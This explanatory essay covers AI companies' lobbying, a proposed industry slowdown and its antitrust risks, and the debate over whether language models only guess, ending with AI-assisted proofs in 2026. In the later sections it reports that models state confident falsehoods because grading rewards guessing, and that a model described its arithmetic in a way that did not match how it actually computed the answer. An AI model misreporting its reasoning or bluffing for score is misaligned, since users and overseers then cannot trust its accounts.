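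The evidence best supports the prediction about newcomers, because start-up investors opposed nearly every strict rule. But this is weak support for the moat claim, since the same investors would oppose a rule that cost everyone money. The prediction about small firms has the least support, because almost every American proposal explicitly exempted them, and AI companies often suggested the thresholds themselves.

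Critics respond to cases in which incumbents fought regulation by arguing that companies support it in general but oppose specific rules. OpenAI's conduct fits this description well. Altman asked the Senate for licences after the company had lobbied against a less demanding label in Europe. OpenAI then opposed SB 1047, arguing that Congress should act, and seven months later asked for relief from state laws even though Congress had not acted. Anthropic's June framework and October draft follow the same pattern on a smaller scale.

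Praising regulation while blocking each bill is a serious charge, but it differs from building a moat. A moat requires strict rules, whereas blocking each bill results in no rules and leaves newcomers as free as anyone. The public statements of such a company serve to delay legislation or earn goodwill. It matters which charge is right in a given case, because a legislator should look for ways to loosen a bill if they suspect a moat and to strengthen it if they suspect obstruction.

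Opposing a particular bill is not always hypocrisy, because bills can be badly written. One way to judge is by what the company proposed instead. Anthropic asked for specific changes to SB 1047, got several of them and then gave the bill cautious support. OpenAI asked for federal legislation, which did not exist at the time.

Anthropic's record is the hardest to explain as only an attempt to block regulation. It opposed the ban on state laws, funded campaigns that its competitors' executives were spending far more to defeat, and angered an administration that could hurt its business. Its leaders may believe what they say about the danger. But a law that endorses the company's existing practices is also good publicity with the banks, hospitals and governments it sells to, which pay for a supplier they consider careful. Both explanations predict support for rules that large developers can meet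 and that exempt small ones, so we can't tell from its lobbying which is correct.

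## The 2026 request to slow down together

In September 2026 Dario Amodei asked the US government to let Anthropic and its competitors cooperate on slowing AI development. His request tests the moat claim more directly than any of the bills do, because competition law exists largely to stop leading companies from agreeing not to compete.

Amodei gave two reasons in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. AI had advanced much faster since the summer because AI systems were helping to build their successors. OpenAI's Hugging Face incident in July had also convinced him that a more capable system with similar faults could do catastrophic damage. If a slowdown gave researchers even an extra year or two to make models safer, he thought, it could greatly reduce the danger. He proposed three steps:

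1. Every frontier developer gives outside evaluators ongoing, employee-like access, so that they can check whether it keeps its safety commitments. Anthropic promised to do this whatever its competitors did.
2. Frontier developers in democracies agree on common safety standards and on limits to "the rate of unchecked AI progress".
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

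Companies would keep training and improving models under this plan, but more slowly. Amodei said some of the coordination in the second step was "legally challenging" and would need government support. *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amodei wanted a narrow antitrust waiver for safety discussions between competitors. Governments would have to permit these discussions but would not have to take part.

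Anthropic had raised the idea three months earlier, in June, when its research institute wrote that the company expected to slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same. That month, the legal researcher Felstead (2026) warned in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that antitrust law might forbid such an agreement. Amodei therefore already had a reason to ask for a waiver before the alarm in September.

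Within a day of the essay, Sam Altman agreed that "we need to pace the frontier" and said OpenAI would also give evaluators employee-like access. Elon Musk posted, "Dario is right." Two days after the essay, Altman added that his company planned to go ahead even without new laws or protection from antitrust rules. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed the next day that the company had already been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks.

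### Why competition law is wary

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law, bans agreements that restrain trade. Courts judge most agreements between competitors by the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. But they treat a few kinds as illegal "per se", so the companies can't argue that they had a good reason. Agreements to limit output are a standard example. If two cement makers agree to produce less, cement becomes scarce and both can charge more.

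An agreement to limit improvement can have a similar effect. Suppose two AI companies each spend $5 billion a year on better models, mainly because they would otherwise lose customers to each other. If both agree to spend $3 billion, each saves $2 billion and probably keeps its customers, who have nothing better to switch to. Existing models also stay valuable for longer, so the companies have less reason to cut prices. They could still undercut each other, but they would have given up one of their main ways of competing.

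Regulators have punished companies for agreeing to limit technical competition, even when they didn't fix prices. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust beyond what the law required. That agreement made the product more harmful to the public, whereas Amodei says his proposed agreement would make AI safer.

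US courts may not accept safety as a defence. Felstead cites a Supreme Court case about an engineers' association that banned competitive bidding, arguing that competing on price would lead to dangerous work. The court rejected this as an attack on the basic policy of the Sherman Act, which assumes that competition is good for the public. Felstead thinks judges might be more lenient about AI, since its worst risks would fall on people who never bought the product. But a company's lawyers would still have to consider the risk of years of litigation and damages of three times the harm.

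A US waiver would also leave the companies exposed in Europe. The European Commission stopped granting individual exemptions in 2004, and Constantin notes that it has since offered informal protection for standards agreed between competitors only when they concern sustainability.

### Why a company might not slow down alone

The argument for allowing coordination is that each company might want everyone to slow down but lose out if it slowed down alone. The table gives invented payoffs for two companies, where higher numbers are better.

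| | Firm B slows | Firm B races |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm A slows** | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 0, B gets 4 |
| **Firm A races** | A gets 4, B gets 0 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

Both firms would rather slow down together and get 3 each than race and get 1 each. But if B slows, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by slowing. If B races, A gets 1 by racing and nothing by slowing. A does better by racing whatever B does, and the same is true for B, so both race and get 1. A binding agreement could change this. If a firm faced a penalty of 2 for racing after promising to slow, then as long as the other firm slowed, it would get 2 by cheating and 3 by keeping its promise.

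Felstead quotes a paper by the philosopher Amanda Askell and others that describes competition over AI safety as a collective action problem of this sort. He also cites a 2023 open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a think tank concerned with extreme risks, that called for a six-month pause in training. Tens of thousands of people signed it, but no developer paused. Felstead thinks this was because none could be confident that the others would follow.

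Anthropic's statement in June implies a slightly different game. A company that would slow down if its competitors did must prefer slowing together to racing ahead alone, perhaps because it fears what it would build. Suppose racing alone is worth 2 to each firm instead of 4. Each firm then does best by matching the other, and A should slow down if it thinks B is more than 50 percent likely to slow down. These firms need information about each other more than a penalty. Embedded evaluators could supply it by publicly confirming that each company had slowed down. The companies might then need no binding agreement, which is the part most likely to be illegal.

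The original table could equally describe a cartel. If "slows" means keeping prices high and "races" means cutting them, the firms have the same reasons to cooperate and the same temptation to cheat. The payoffs don't include the public, who gain from a slowdown if the danger is real but otherwise wait longer for better products. So the fact that companies face a collective action problem doesn't mean anyone should help them solve it.

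The table also leaves out other competitors. Suppose the leaders agree to make six months' worth of progress in a year, while an outsider four months behind continues at full speed. The outsider gains half a month every month and catches up in eight months. Catching up might take longer if the outsider has been copying the leaders, but a slowdown that binds only the leaders still weakens their position. To build a moat, they would also need something to hold the outsider back. Amodei wrote that coordination would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage", which would be hard unless their challengers slowed down too.

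### How critics answered

Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), made this connection three days after Altman's first reply. He said at Georgetown University that companies that wanted both new regulations and an antitrust exemption were "asking for barriers to entry that will insulate their incumbency from challenge". He thought "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of the combination. Godoy (2026) reports in *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* that he was giving his personal opinion and did not name Anthropic.

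Ferguson's argument is stronger than an objection to the exemption alone, because regulation could stop newcomers from overtaking companies that had agreed to slow down. How well his argument applies to Anthropic depends on the regulations. Anthropic's June framework would have done little to keep out most start-ups, because it exempted them. But it would have covered a challenger that spent more than $1 billion on AI research, and newcomers of that size are the biggest threat to an incumbent.

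The Trump administration applied the "moat-digging" label to a larger request than the one Amodei made publicly. He had asked for a narrow waiver, but Law360 describes AI companies approaching Congress and federal regulators for a "broad exemption" that would let them coordinate a slowdown. A waiver for safety discussions would let engineers from competing companies compare test results, while a broad exemption could protect an agreement about when to release products. If the companies asked for more in private than Amodei did in public, the administration had more reason to be suspicious than his essay alone would give it.

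Dave Karpf, who studies technology and politics at George Washington University, thinks Amodei means what he says but shouldn't be trusted to design the rules. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026), he describes the plan as "a series of proposals that all benefit Anthropic" and predicts that the company will revise them if they get in its way. He points out that Anthropic was winning the commercial race when Amodei suggested slowing it, and that Amodei was "not worried enough to delay going public".

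Like Amodei's November principles, the plan could help Anthropic by preserving its lead and restraining its Chinese competitors. Karpf's prediction about revisions also looked accurate when Anthropic circulated a much weaker bill in October.

His account explains the reaction of Anthropic's competitors less well. If the plan gave Anthropic an advantage over the rest of the industry, OpenAI had little reason to endorse it within a day. Altman may have seen an advantage for OpenAI too, or he may have realised that he had nothing to lose by agreeing in public. Anthropic's later decision to postpone its next training run also counts against his account, since a company that slows down alone gets the worst outcome in the payoff table. However, two months is a small sacrifice if its competitors are also slowing down.

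Karpf's larger objection is that companies would regulate themselves. Amodei compared embedded evaluators to supervisors who work inside banks, but Karpf replies that banks accept supervisors because the government requires them to. He doubts that monitoring would work without government enforcement. He also agrees with Lina Khan, a former FTC chair, that the FTC could do much more to hold AI companies responsible for harm. His objection to self-regulation would apply even if the plan gave Anthropic no commercial advantage.

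Hanley and Rao of the Open Markets Institute, an anti-monopoly group, want companies to hold safety talks without the exemption, as a stopgap "until real leadership arrives in Washington". Their argument depends on whether companies can cooperate usefully under existing law. If so, it is reasonable to ask why else the companies want an exemption.

### A lawsuit over the public statements

Four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI in a federal court in California on 18 September. Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'* describes them as AI users in Florida and California. Their complaint, Buist v. Anthropic, alleges that the four companies illegally agreed to slow the improvement of their competing products. The plaintiffs also want to represent other consumers, and they ask for a court order against the companies and three times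 their damages.

The plaintiffs rely on executives' public statements and press reports, and say the companies made their agreement "in public". They treat Amodei's essay as the offer and Altman's reply as the acceptance. They cite the request for a waiver as evidence that the companies knew the legal risk, and Altman's decision to go ahead without one as evidence of intent. Stan found no secret emails or informant in the complaint, though cartel cases often depend on such evidence.

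This is awkward for a company that wants to cooperate legally, because asking for permission can help someone sue it. The request is also weak evidence of a cartel, since most cartels try to avoid attention. But openness is not a complete defence. Airlines, for example, could coordinate fares by announcing increases in advance and waiting to see whether competitors matched them.

The plaintiffs' main difficulty may be proving an agreement. Altman promised to match Anthropic on evaluators and supported the general aim of slowing down, but neither he nor Musk named a rate of progress or a date in their replies. Two companies can legally make the same decision if each makes it independently. Lehane's statement that OpenAI had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for weeks helps the plaintiffs more because it suggests that the companies were talking privately, and what they discussed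 will matter more than anything in the essay.

The plaintiffs would also have to show that the slowdown harmed them. According to Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026), they allege that paying subscribers might receive improvements later than they otherwise would. The moat claim, by contrast, concerns harm to newcomers. The plaintiffs don't allege that the companies invented their safety concerns, and under the Supreme Court's reasoning in the engineers' case, sincere concern might not protect the companies anyway. The court hearing the lawsuit does not appear to have ruled on any of this by early December 2026.

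### Whether safety talks need an exemption

Companies can cooperate on safety without agreeing to slow down. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) discusses joint testing, sharing information and pooling resources. Felstead thinks fear of antitrust enforcement may discourage even clearly beneficial cooperation. A pause is the hardest case because it directly affects what companies sell.

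Felstead uses a proposal by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett to show how the legal risk varies. Under their scheme, a developer whose model failed a test for dangerous abilities would stop working on it. Other developers would hear about the failure and pause work on similar models until they had met agreed safety standards. If each company decided for itself whether to pause, there would be little legal risk, but also little reason to expect the others to follow. A formal agreement would be much riskier, because a court could treat it as an illegal limit on output.

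In an intermediate version, each company signs a separate contract with the same auditor, who runs the tests and decides when a pause begins. Felstead thinks this would be easier to defend, though one company's failed test would still hold back another company's product. The commitments, inspections and penalties that make a pause more reliable also help a plaintiff prove that the companies had an agreement.

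Most antitrust experts who answered a question from the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, opposed a special antitrust exemption. The Chamber's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) quotes them anonymously. Their most common view was that existing law could handle legitimate cooperation but that guidance from regulators would help. One expert recalled "a long history" of industries using safety as an excuse for anti-competitive standards. Another preferred regulating AI directly, and at least one would accept an exemption for explicit coordination.

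These experts disagree with Felstead less than it may seem. Existing law plausibly allows researchers to compare dangerous behaviours they have found, but Felstead's main concern is a binding pause. He also opposes a general exemption for AI companies, and would welcome guidance on when a court should weigh the benefits of a pause instead of condemning it automatically. That guidance may come. In February 2026, the FTC and the Justice Department opened a joint inquiry into whether to replace their withdrawn guidelines for cooperation between competitors, and the Mercatus Center has published a response.

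Several of the Chamber's experts suggested a business review letter, in which the Justice Department tells a company whether it intends to challenge a plan. A letter would offer some reassurance, but it wouldn't prevent consumers or state attorneys general from suing. The Buist plaintiffs could have filed the same complaint even if the department had approved the slowdown. Only a statute could firmly protect companies from private lawsuits, which is a legitimate reason to ask Congress for one.

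Senators had begun work on a smaller antitrust exemption before Amodei published his essay. Gold (2026), in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, reports that they had secured one for AI companies in the annual defence policy bill earlier in the year. The effort, associated with the Republican Jim Banks and the Democrat Adam Schiff, concerned sharing information about threats. For example, a company that discovered hackers using its model in a new way could warn its competitors the same day without discussing any company's future products.

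This approach has a precedent. In an earlier Lawfare article, Felstead suggested copying the antitrust exemption for sharing information about cyberattacks. Congress created that exemption in 2015 and stated that it did not allow companies to fix prices, divide up markets or exchange plans for future competition. Congress also set the law to expire after ten years unless renewed.

### Telling safety cooperation from a cartel

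An agreement would be more useful for safety and less useful to a cartel if a government body supervised it, the companies did not discuss prices or product plans, the agreement ended on a fixed date unless someone justified renewing it, and newcomers could take part on fair terms. The table applies these four tests to Amodei's second step and to two alternatives that Felstead discusses.

| | Amodei's coordination step | Pauses run by a shared auditor | A law requiring pauses |
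|---|---|---|---|
| Government supervision | Permission, but no required role in the talks | None required | Yes |
| No talk of prices or products | Meant for safety, but limits on progress affect products | Companies learn that a competitor's model failed | Companies need not talk to each other |
| End date | None in the outline of the three steps | Each pause ends when models meet safety standards | Depends on the law |
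| Fair to newcomers | Covers frontier developers in democracies | Depends on who sets the standards | Can apply the same limits to everyone |

Amodei's September plan is weakest on supervision. Embedded evaluators could check whether a company kept its promises, but nobody outside the industry would have to decide whether the promises were good for the public. His November principles for legislation would partly fix this by letting the government block a training run. Felstead considers a legal requirement the cleanest solution, because companies that obey a law aren't conspiring with each other.

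Keeping product plans out of the discussion is harder, since a slowdown is partly a decision about products. Each company could report separately to a government agency, which would then set the limits. Anthropic would need to know its own limits, but not when OpenAI planned its next release. Companies could still warn each other directly about newly discovered dangers, under an exemption like the one for sharing information about cyberattacks.

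An end date would prevent a temporary emergency measure from becoming a permanent way to avoid competing. It would also give the companies a reason to use the time well, because they would have to show Congress what they had learned before it agreed to an extension. A fixed date could end a pause before anyone had solved the safety problem, so legislators might combine it with a faster renewal process.

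The terms for admitting newcomers need careful wording, because a cartel would also want newcomers to join if joining forced them to slow down. A fairer agreement would let a smaller developer continue at full speed until its models became as dangerous as the ones that prompted the slowdown. It would also give that developer a say in the standards before they applied to it. Aidan Gomez of Cohere had asked for something similar when he objected to market leaders writing the rules for everyone else.

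## Whether language models only make probabilistic guesses

Unlike the disputes over funding, licences and cartels, the claim that language models only make probabilistic guesses is about what the technology can do. The technical description behind the claim is accurate, so the disagreement is mostly about whether the word "only" is justified.

### How a model chooses a word

If xₜ is the token in position t of a text, the probability that a language model assigns to it is

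p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

where the vertical bar means "given". The model first calculates a score for each token in its vocabulary. A formula called the softmax then turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1:

p(token) = e^(its score) ÷ (sum of e^(score) over all tokens)

Here e is a constant, about 2.718. Suppose only three words could follow "The cat sat on the", with scores of 4, 2 and 1.

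| Next word | Score | e^(score) | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| mat | 4 | 54.6 | 84% |
| sofa | 2 | 7.4 | 11% |
| roof | 1 | 2.7 | 4% |

The program draws one word at random with these odds, so it would write "mat" about 84 times in 100. A developer can instead make the program always take the most probable word, and it will then give nearly the same answer whenever it gets the same prompt.

During training, as the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell explains in The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence*, the model receives a passage with the last word missing and has to predict it. A quantity called the loss measures how badly it did over a text of T tokens:

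loss = −(1/T) × (sum of log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁) over all T tokens)

In the example, the loss is 0.17 if the missing word was "mat" and 3.17 if it was "roof". The training software adjusts the model's parameters slightly to reduce the loss, then repeats this over trillions of tokens. The formula rewards the model for giving a high probability to whatever the writer wrote, including mistakes, and has no term for truth or meaning.

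### The octopus and the parrot

The best-known argument that models trained this way lack understanding comes from *Climbing towards NLU* (2020), by the linguist Emily Bender (who later co-wrote *The Myth of AGI*) and Alexander Koller. They imagine two English speakers stranded on separate islands who send each other messages through an undersea cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and has never seen the islands, but it eventually learns to predict how one islander will reply to the other. Then it cuts the cable and sends the replies itself.

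The octopus handles small talk well. When the remaining islander describes a coconut catapult she has built and asks for comments, it can send vague praise, although it has no idea what a coconut is. But when a bear attacks her and she asks how to make a weapon out of some sticks, it can't help.

Bender and Koller define meaning as the relation between words and what a speaker intends to communicate, which usually involves something outside language. The octopus has only the words, which they call "form". They conclude that a system trained only on form "has a priori no way to learn meaning". They leave open whether a system could learn some meaning from text combined with information about the world, such as pictures.

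A year later Bender, Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell published *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021). Much of the paper is about the energy large models use and the prejudices in their training text, but people mostly remember the title. A stochastic (random) parrot stitches together pieces of language according to how often they occur together, "without any reference to meaning". The danger is that readers supply the meaning themselves and credit it to the machine.

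The original argument concludes that a model trained only on form lacks understanding. Popular versions add that a model without understanding also lacks ability. The bear example encourages this extra step because the octopus fails at a practical task. This step is also the easiest to test. Bender and Koller sent the bear message to GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, and got useless replies. GPT-2 also struggled to complete "Three plus five equals". Later models have handled both for years, so the failures came from GPT-2's limits and not from the training method.

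The first step has a different problem in that it no longer describes the leading products. Developers now train models on images and the results of running code as well as on text, and Bender and Koller's strict conclusion never covered such systems. Bender has not softened her general view, however. In *Artificial Intelligence* (Bender, 2026), published in January, she maintains that the term doesn't refer to any coherent set of technologies, present or near-future.

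Salvaggio (2025), in *Most Researchers Do Not Believe AGI Is Imminent*, makes a more careful version of the argument. A bridge that holds up traffic shows that the engineering worked, but it doesn't show that bridges understand gravity. Similarly, a model that writes well doesn't confirm anyone's theory about how it does so. This is a fair warning against judging by output alone, but it applies equally to people who conclude from the output that nothing interesting is happening inside the model.

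### What happens before the prediction

A probability can come from many kinds of calculation. A forecaster who gives a 70 percent chance of rain may have checked an almanac or simulated the atmosphere. After "17 × 24 =", a program could assign 408 a high probability because it had stored that line from a textbook or because it had multiplied the numbers.

A language model has to use some general procedure for passages it has never encountered, because it can't store every possible passage. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁹⁴ possible passages of 20 tokens, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. The procedure might be a crude shortcut or a good working model of the subject, and researchers have to look inside the language model to find out which.

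In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small model to predict the next move in the board game Othello, using lists of moves from about 20 million computer-generated games. They did not show it the board or tell it the rules, but its top prediction was illegal only about 0.01 percent of the time. It did almost as well on games that started with an opening the researchers had removed from the training data, which is evidence against memorisation.

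The researchers then trained a second program to read the contents of each square from the first model's internal activity, and it was wrong about fewer than 2 percent of squares. To test whether the first model used this information, they altered its activity as if one piece had changed colour. Its predictions shifted to moves that would be legal on the altered board. Training only on lists of moves had therefore produced a representation of the game that affected the model's predictions.

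Othello is a small domain with perfect data, but in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic studied a commercial product, Claude 3.5 Haiku. They looked for "features", patterns of activity that correspond to recognisable concepts, and traced how these affected one another. When they asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, features for Texas became active first, and these led to "Austin". When they replaced the Texas features with ones for California, the model answered "Sacramento". The model was combining two facts rather than simply repeating a sentence that linked Dallas to Austin.

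They also found that the model planned ahead when writing rhymes. After the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", features for "rabbit" were active before the model wrote any of the next line, which ended in that word. When the researchers suppressed those features, the model wrote a different line ending in "habit". It still produced one token at a time, but it selected a rhyme in advance and chose the earlier words to lead up to it.

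One of their results partly supports the parrot view. To add 36 and 59, the model used one route to estimate the size of the answer and another to work out that it ended in 5. When asked how it had done the sum, it described the school method of carrying the one. Its explanation imitated what people write about addition, but it had calculated the answer differently. Users therefore can't rely on a model's account of its own reasoning.

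Anthropic has a commercial interest in finding impressive things inside its product, and the researchers got a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. But the interventions are stronger evidence than a description would be, because changing the supposed cause changed the answer. Other researchers can try the same methods on open-weight models.

Keyon Vafa and colleagues reported a contrary result in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025). They trained a model on simulated planetary orbits, and it learned to predict the planets' future positions very accurately. They then trained it a little further to predict the forces on the planets, which should have been easy if it had learned something like Newton's law of gravitation. Its predictions were poor, and the formulas that best described them made no physical sense and differed between samples of solar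 systems.

Vafa and colleagues also went back to Othello and found that when their models got the board wrong, the incorrect board often allowed the same next moves as the real one. The models seemed to have kept enough of the position to predict a legal move, but not always more. This suggests that the hidden board can be less complete than a high score implies, though it doesn't overturn Li's result.

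Newton's law is valuable because it also applies to falling apples and rockets. A model that has learned only a collection of shortcuts for orbits will fail on anything else. Accurate prediction can therefore come from either a real grasp of a subject or shortcuts that work within familiar limits, and neither the formula nor the accuracy shows which. The orbit model was small and specialised, so its failure doesn't prove that larger models work the same way.

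### Puzzles that defeated reasoning models

By 2025 most leading developers had "reasoning" models, which generate a long series of working steps before giving an answer. Parshin Shojaee and colleagues at Apple tested several in *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) on puzzles they could make gradually harder. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks between three pegs without placing a larger disk on a smaller one.

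Ordinary models did as well as reasoning models or better on easy versions of the puzzles. The reasoning models did better on moderate versions, but both kinds failed completely on hard ones. As the puzzles neared the difficulty at which the reasoning models failed, those models began to produce fewer working steps, even though they had room for more. Giving them the solution method for the Tower of Hanoi hardly helped.

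Gizmodo cited the paper as evidence that language models can't reach AGI, but its puzzles are too narrow to support that. Some of the failures were the researchers' fault. Alex Lawsen pointed out in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) that their larger river-crossing puzzles had no solution. He also argued that the longest Hanoi answers would exceed the models' output limits, and that models could instead write a short program to solve the puzzle. Lawsen wrote his reply partly as a joke, with an AI model as co-author, and it contained errors, but he was right about the river crossings.

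Iñaki Dellibarda Varela and colleagues repeated the tests in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025). Once they removed the impossible river crossings, models solved versions with more than 100 pairs of travellers. But the models still had trouble with the Tower of Hanoi at around eight disks, even when the researchers let them work through it in stages, so output limits were not the whole explanation.

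Compounding errors explain some of the apparent collapse. A tower of 10 disks takes 1,023 moves, and a single mistake spoils the solution, so a model that gets 99.9 percent of its moves right will solve the puzzle only about 36 percent of the time. A person writing out the moves by hand might do no better, though a person could notice the mistake and go back. The experiments were good evidence that the models of early 2025 couldn't follow long procedures reliably, but weaker evidence about reasoning in general, and those models are now out of date.

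The study behind Gizmodo's other example, which called step-by-step reasoning "a mirage", has a similar limit. Chengshuai Zhao and colleagues trained small models from scratch on artificial tasks with strings of letters. The models' reasoning broke down when a test differed from their training examples. The result is consistent with the orbit experiment, but we may not learn much from such small models about ones trained on a large share of the written record.

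### Training that rewards correct answers

Developers no longer train their models only to predict text. After that first stage, they use reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for getting good results. In the simplest version, the model makes several attempts at a problem with a known answer. A program checks each one, and the training software makes the steps in the successful attempts more probable. The aim is to increase

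expected reward = sum of p(answer | question) × reward(answer) over all possible answers

Suppose a model tries a mathematics problem 10 times and gets it right twice. Training will make it more likely to use the methods from those two attempts, whether or not a person would have written them. The model still produces a probability for each token. Much like a chess program's preference for a move, that probability now depends on what tends to succeed, so it is no longer an estimate of what a human author would write next.

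In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese developer DeepSeek applied reinforcement learning, with automatic checks on answers, to a model that had learned by predicting text. The model's score on a difficult American school mathematics competition rose from 15.6 percent to 71 percent.

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (2025), Yang Yue and colleagues questioned whether such training adds new abilities. When they gave the original models hundreds of attempts at each problem, those models solved as many problems as the further-trained ones, or more. The extra training seemed to make models better at finding solutions they could already reach by luck. That is a good reason not to exaggerate what the training does, but finding an answer in one attempt instead of several hundred is very useful to someone who needs one right answer.

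Yann LeCun has long made another argument, that errors multiply when a model generates text one token at a time. If each step has a 99 percent chance of being right, a chain of 1,000 steps has only about 1 chance in 23,000 of being error-free. The arithmetic is correct, but it assumes that nobody catches mistakes. If a checker rejects each bad step and the model can try again, the model will need only about 1,010 tries in total to complete all 1,000 steps. Checking therefore catches errors during use as well as providing a reward during training.

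### Why models state falsehoods

The most familiar evidence for the claim that language models only guess is their hallucinations, which are fluent but false statements. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), by Adam Kalai and Ofir Nachum of OpenAI and two colleagues, traces hallucinations to both stages of training.

In the first stage, some errors arise because some facts follow no pattern that a model could learn. A person's birthday, for example, can't be worked out from anything else about them. Kalai and colleagues show that if a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear there only once, a model that always answers should get at least about a fifth of birthdays wrong, even if every birthday in the text is correct. The model has learned what a birthday looks like, so it produces a plausible date.

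A model could avoid the error by admitting that it doesn't know. The second stage often discourages this, because most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model that guesses will score higher than one that admits uncertainty, just as a student will score higher by guessing than by leaving multiple-choice questions blank when there is no penalty for mistakes.

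Kalai and colleagues propose to change the marking. Suppose a test gives one point for a correct answer, takes away three for a wrong one and gives zero for "I don't know". A model with probability p of being right can expect to score

p − 3(1 − p) = 4p − 3

which is above zero only if p is more than 75 percent. Guessing no longer pays unless the model is fairly sure.

This analysis supports the critics' claim that learning to predict text teaches a model to produce plausible falsehoods, but it is also evidence that something can be done about them. Anthropic's tracing study offers a possible mechanism for these falsehoods. Claude 3.5 Haiku had internal features that made it decline questions by default, and features for familiar names switched them off. Hallucinations could occur when a name was familiar enough to switch off the refusal but the model had almost no information about the person.

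### The proofs of 2026

Mathematics is a good test of the guessing claim, because a proof of an open problem can't be in the training text and a plausible argument with one false step fails as a proof. In May 2026 an OpenAI model resolved a well-known geometry problem posed by Paul Erdős. In August, Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) described Claude's failed attempt to prove the Riemann hypothesis and its progress on a related question. In September an OpenAI model settled the Navier-Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. It was only the second of the seven Millennium Prize Problems to be solved, according to Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy*.

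On 6 October OpenAI released hundreds of results. One was a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that for many optimisation problems, computers can't efficiently find approximations even slightly better than those standard methods give. Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, describes the proof in *The Mathocalypse* (2026), a blog post by her husband, the University of Texas computer scientist Scott Aaronson. She wrote that the proof "invents a completely new bizarre code" and called its methods "alien craziness".

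Another result answered a question about quantum computers that Aaronson and a colleague posed in 2007, and the answer was the opposite of what most experts expected. A model that could only repeat the consensus in its training text would have been unlikely to find that answer.

On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis he had produced with Claude. The hypothesis, from 1859, concerns how evenly the prime numbers are spread. It says the number of primes up to n is very close to what you would expect if each whole number x had an independent 1/ln(x) chance of being prime (Aaronson, 2026, *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*). Three days later, Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof of another famous conjecture, VP≠VNP, which separates formulas that are easy to compute from ones that are hard.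 The two companies' proofs established different limits (Aaronson, 2026, *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*).

Few people expected this. Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that expert forecasters had given a 10 percent chance that anyone would solve another Millennium problem by the end of the year. Terence Tao, one of the world's leading mathematicians, had recently guessed that an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis might come in 2050.

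Alpöge published the proof as 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of an argument. The communities that maintain Lean and its mathematical library, Mathlib, certified it a day later and described how in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Dozens of people compiled the code. Two independent tools confirmed that it proved the hypothesis as experts had already written it in Mathlib, rather than an easier statement that looked similar. Several separate checkers then approved the proof, including two that come with a formal proof that they can't accept a false one, however convincing it sounds.

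These results refute the claim that language models can only recombine things people have already written, unless "recombine" also covers everything mathematicians do. They also refute the argument that language models can't do original intellectual work because they were trained to predict text. Luck can't explain the results, because the chance of producing even a short proof by typing at random is negligible.

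These results don't refute the weaker claim that making language models bigger will not be enough, because the systems behind them relied on more than size, including training that rewards success. The results are also little evidence about meaning as Bender and Koller defined it. A Lean proof is correct because of its form alone, so the octopus in their thought experiment could write one without any experience of the things words refer to. Defenders of the original argument can keep their view of understanding, but they can no longer use it to predict what a model will fail to do.

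### How much of the work was the machine's

The AI critic Gary Marcus calls the Riemann proof "truly, genuinely amazing" but denies that AI did it alone. In *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!* (Marcus, 2026), he points out that a brilliant mathematician guided the work for months. The proof also depended on Lean and on Mathlib, which contains more than two million lines of mathematics that people had put into a form computers can check. Marcus compares the achievement to Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997 and had little effect outside chess.

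He is right that the proof was a collaboration, although Alpöge himself said that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line" (McBurnett, 2026, *After the heroes*). The October results are harder to credit to human guidance, because OpenAI said that most of them came from a single prompt to a single AI agent (Dent, 2026, *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*). Torres (2026, *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*) also contrasts that release with Alpöge's months of work.

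The Deep Blue comparison is also imperfect, because Deep Blue could only play chess, while the companies' language models also write software and answer questions about law. But Marcus's main point doesn't depend on the comparison. Few other fields have anything like Lean, so success in mathematics might not carry over to medicine or business.

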